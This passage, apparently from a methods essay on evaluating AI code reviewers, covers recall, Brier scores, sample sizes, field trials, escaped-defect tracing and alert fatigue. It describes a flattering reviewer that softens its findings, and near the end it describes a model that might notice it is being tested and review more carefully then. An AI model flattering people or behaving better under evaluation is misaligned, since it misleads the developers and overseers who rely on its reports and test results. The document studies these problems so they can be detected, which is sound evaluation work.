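The flattering reviewer has the highest acceptance rate of the three, at 77%, although it misses 16 of the 20 serious defects. Its rate is high because of its comments on minor defects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) advises researchers to treat acceptance as "a response signal rather than a measure of precision". Here, acceptance is an even worse guide to recall than to precision.

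Ordinary recall also ranks the two reviewers in the wrong order, since the flattering reviewer reports 64 of the 100 defects and the well-calibrated one reports 56. The well-calibrated reviewer scores higher only when serious defects count for more.

The noisy reviewer has the highest weighted recall, but it finds no more serious defects than the well-calibrated one. The noisy reviewer reports 20 more minor defects and raises 100 more false alarms. If each false alarm wastes 10 minutes, finding each of those 20 defects has to be worth 50 minutes to offset the lost time, before counting any loss of attention.

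The flattering and noisy reviewers get their Brier scores from different mistakes. The flattering reviewer assigns 40% confidence to every finding, though 86% of them are correct, as a reviewer might if it softened all its criticism. The noisy one assigns 90% confidence to every finding and is right 39% of the time. The well-calibrated reviewer assigns 90% confidence to 50 of its findings, of which 45 are correct, and 40% to the other 26, of which 11 are correct.

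If the flattering reviewer had assigned 90% confidence to every finding it reported, its Brier score would have been 0.12, the best in the table. The score covers only reported findings, so it should always be read alongside recall.

### How many defects the test needs

Suppose one reviewer detects 30% of defects and another detects 40%. The usual formula for the number of defects each must review is

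*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real one. This works out as 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 353 defects per reviewer.

With only 50 defects each, the better reviewer would do no better than the worse one about one time in six.

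A team needs fewer defects if it tests both reviewers on the same ones, because differences in difficulty then matter less. Suppose only the better reviewer finds 15% of the defects, only the worse one finds another 5%, and they agree about the rest. About 155 defects would then be enough. Running the same 50 defects seven times is no substitute for using more defects, because it shows how consistent a reviewer is on those 50 but little about how it would do on others.

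Serious defects are the hardest to collect, and a comparison restricted to them needs as many cases as one that covers all defects. Few teams have 155 past defects as bad as a double charge, so most may have to pool cases with other teams or settle for detecting only large differences.

A company can afford the computing. Claude Opus 5 cost an average of $2.97 per review in the study by Yang and colleagues. At that price, reviewing 353 defective changes and 353 sound ones, each with three descriptions, would cost about $6,300, not counting the rebuttals. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, found 78% as many bugs for 21% of the cost. Preparing the cases will probably cost far more than running them, but the team can reuse the cases.

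A team should repeat the tests for flattery and false alarms whenever the model changes. Yang and colleagues found that a prompt asking for more comprehensive findings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by about 5 points but barely changed Claude Opus 5's. An instruction that stopped one model's flattery might likewise not work on its successor.

### How AI comments direct human attention

A colleague may still catch a defect that the AI reviewer misses, unless the AI's comments draw that colleague's attention elsewhere. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, using small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems. The developers wrote 72 reviews, a third of them without help. Another third started from a review by ChatGPT. For the rest, the researchers wrote a starting review that listed every planted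 problem and presented it as the work of an AI.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews kept 89% of the problems it had reported and mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers working alone. ChatGPT found 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers found a median of 50% with or without its reviews, so those who had them added very little to what ChatGPT had found.

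The developers found more low-severity problems with ChatGPT's help but no more high-severity ones. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes without help and 56 minutes with ChatGPT, though the difference was not statistically significant. The complete list of problems didn't make them faster either, because they still had to check it.

Tufano and colleagues warn that 24 reviews per condition may be too few and that their planted problems may not be representative. They also used GPT-4, which is several generations old. But the tendency to focus on flagged lines depends more on people than on the model, and a better AI reviewer might strengthen it because people would trust it more.

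A team could test this by giving some developers the `pay` function with an AI review that mentions only the name `data2`, and giving others the function alone. If fewer people in the first group notice the double charge, the nitpick has done more harm than wasting the minute it takes to read.

One remedy, which Tufano and colleagues recommend, is to show the AI's comments only after the human reviewer has finished, but developers may not like it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, reports a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company that makes software for connected vehicles. Ten employees each reviewed two real pull requests, one with an AI assistant that opened with a summary and a list of concerns, and the other with a version that responded only when asked. The researchers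 rotated which pull request went with which version.

Six of the ten preferred the AI-led version, two preferred help on demand, and two had no clear preference. People liked the AI-led version for large changes and unfamiliar code, but some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted more control. One worried about concentrating on the assistant's suggestions and missing something else, as happened in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

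Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson relied on interviews and observation and didn't count the defects people found. Their results can help a team design a tool that developers will use, but a flattering assistant might have done just as well in the same study.

### Experiments on live reviews

Some effects appear only in everyday work, where developers have deadlines and can ignore the AI reviewer. The most direct experiment is to withhold a random share of its comments. A team could hold back one comment in ten until the human reviewer has finished, then post it before the merge so that the experiment doesn't let defects through. If the withheld comments correctly report 200 defects and human reviewers find 80 of them on their own, people would have missed the other 120 without the AI.

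Meta has run similar randomised trials, but of suggested fixes rather than review comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts code to address a human reviewer's comment. In the first trial, a control group saw no AI suggestions. Changes in the other group spent 5.5% longer in review because reviewers were stopping to check the suggested code. Meta then hid the suggestions from reviewers by default and showed them only to authors. In a second trial, the slowdown was no longer detectable.

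The model had done well in earlier tests, reproducing the human repair exactly in 59% of cases, but no one could have predicted the delay from that figure. The trials measured time and not defects, so they can't show whether the reviews became better or worse.

A team can also vary the reviewer's threshold for commenting. A company might assign half of its teams at random to a reviewer that comments on weaker evidence, then compare escaped defects and time spent on comments. No published study appears to have done this with an AI code reviewer. It would take more data than one might expect, because changes from the same team resemble one another. The standard correction divides the sample by

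1 + (changes per team − 1) × similarity within teams

With 25 teams, 40 changes each and a similarity of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 1,000 changes provide as much information as about 340 unrelated ones. Swapping the thresholds halfway through would account for differences between teams, but developers who had learned to ignore the noisy version might keep ignoring the quiet one.

### Tracing the defects that escaped

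After a bug fix, a team can find the change that introduced the bug and check whether the reviewer saw it, missed it or withdrew a warning about it. This tracing needs a comparison group. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) used AI agents to turn one team's past review comments into 57 checks and apply them to about 500 merged pull requests. Human reviewers and bots had not mentioned most of the problems the checks found. The agents could trace 345 of these unmentioned problems, and 20 of those were in lines that a later fix touched.

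About 17 fixes would have been expected at the rate seen in other new code in the same pull requests, so the 20 observed are not evidence of 20 serious misses. Only about half of the 20 were plausibly related to the problem. The follow-up lasted 2 to 42 days, so it would have missed damage that took longer to appear.

Companies also count reverts, which undo merged changes. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as AI use grew, which counts against the idea that reviewers had become too lenient. But a revert happens only if someone notices a problem, and a double charge might go unnoticed for months.

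Selection can make such figures look far better than they are. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that changes that went through the company's automated review had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. But the system accepts only changes it has already judged low-risk, which would probably have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), also from Meta, tracks defects in changes that authors reviewed themselves with AI assistance, and acknowledges that it can't draw causal conclusions because use was opt-in.

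### Watching for alert fatigue over months

A team can detect alert fatigue by tracking how its developers respond to findings known to be true. Each month, two people who haven't seen the developers' replies could confirm a sample of 50 serious findings, and later check whether the developers fixed the defects or just closed the threads. If developers fix 40 of the 50 in the first month and 27 or 28 in the sixth, the drop is too large to put down to chance. The findings must be similarly severe and hard to fix each month, or the team may mistake harder repairs for declining attention.

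The share of true findings that developers act on is more informative than the overall acceptance rate, which also falls when the reviewer makes more mistakes. If that share falls while precision holds steady, developers have probably stopped reading carefully.

People seem to be paying less attention to code in general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects and counted human review comments per thousand lines changed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for those that didn't. People may have been letting AI reviewers make routine comments, so the figures can't show whether people ignored true findings.

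### Planted defects and recognised tests

A team that runs short of real defects will have to plant some, and planted defects can leave clues. If someone deletes the idempotency key from the call to `charge` in a correct version of `pay`, the line that creates the key may remain, and a reviewer can notice the unused value without understanding payments. The real defect left no such clue because the original author never thought of a key. The team should report results for planted and real defects separately, and trust the results for real defects more if the two disagree.

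A model may also detect that it is being tested, for example from three copies of one pull request with slightly different descriptions or from a project history that stops abruptly. If it reviews more carefully when it detects signs of a test, the results will overstate the quality of its everyday reviews.

To check for this, a team can mix some test changes into the normal queue over several weeks, with ordinary branch names and authors, and compare the results with those for similar changes sent as a batch. If the reviewer reports 70% of the defects in the batch but 50% of those in the queue, the lower figure is the better guide to its performance on real changes. The team has to tell its developers about the tests and block the planted changes from merging. If the two results are similar, the model may still have recognised the tests, so the team should also keep tracing the defects that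 escape from real changes.
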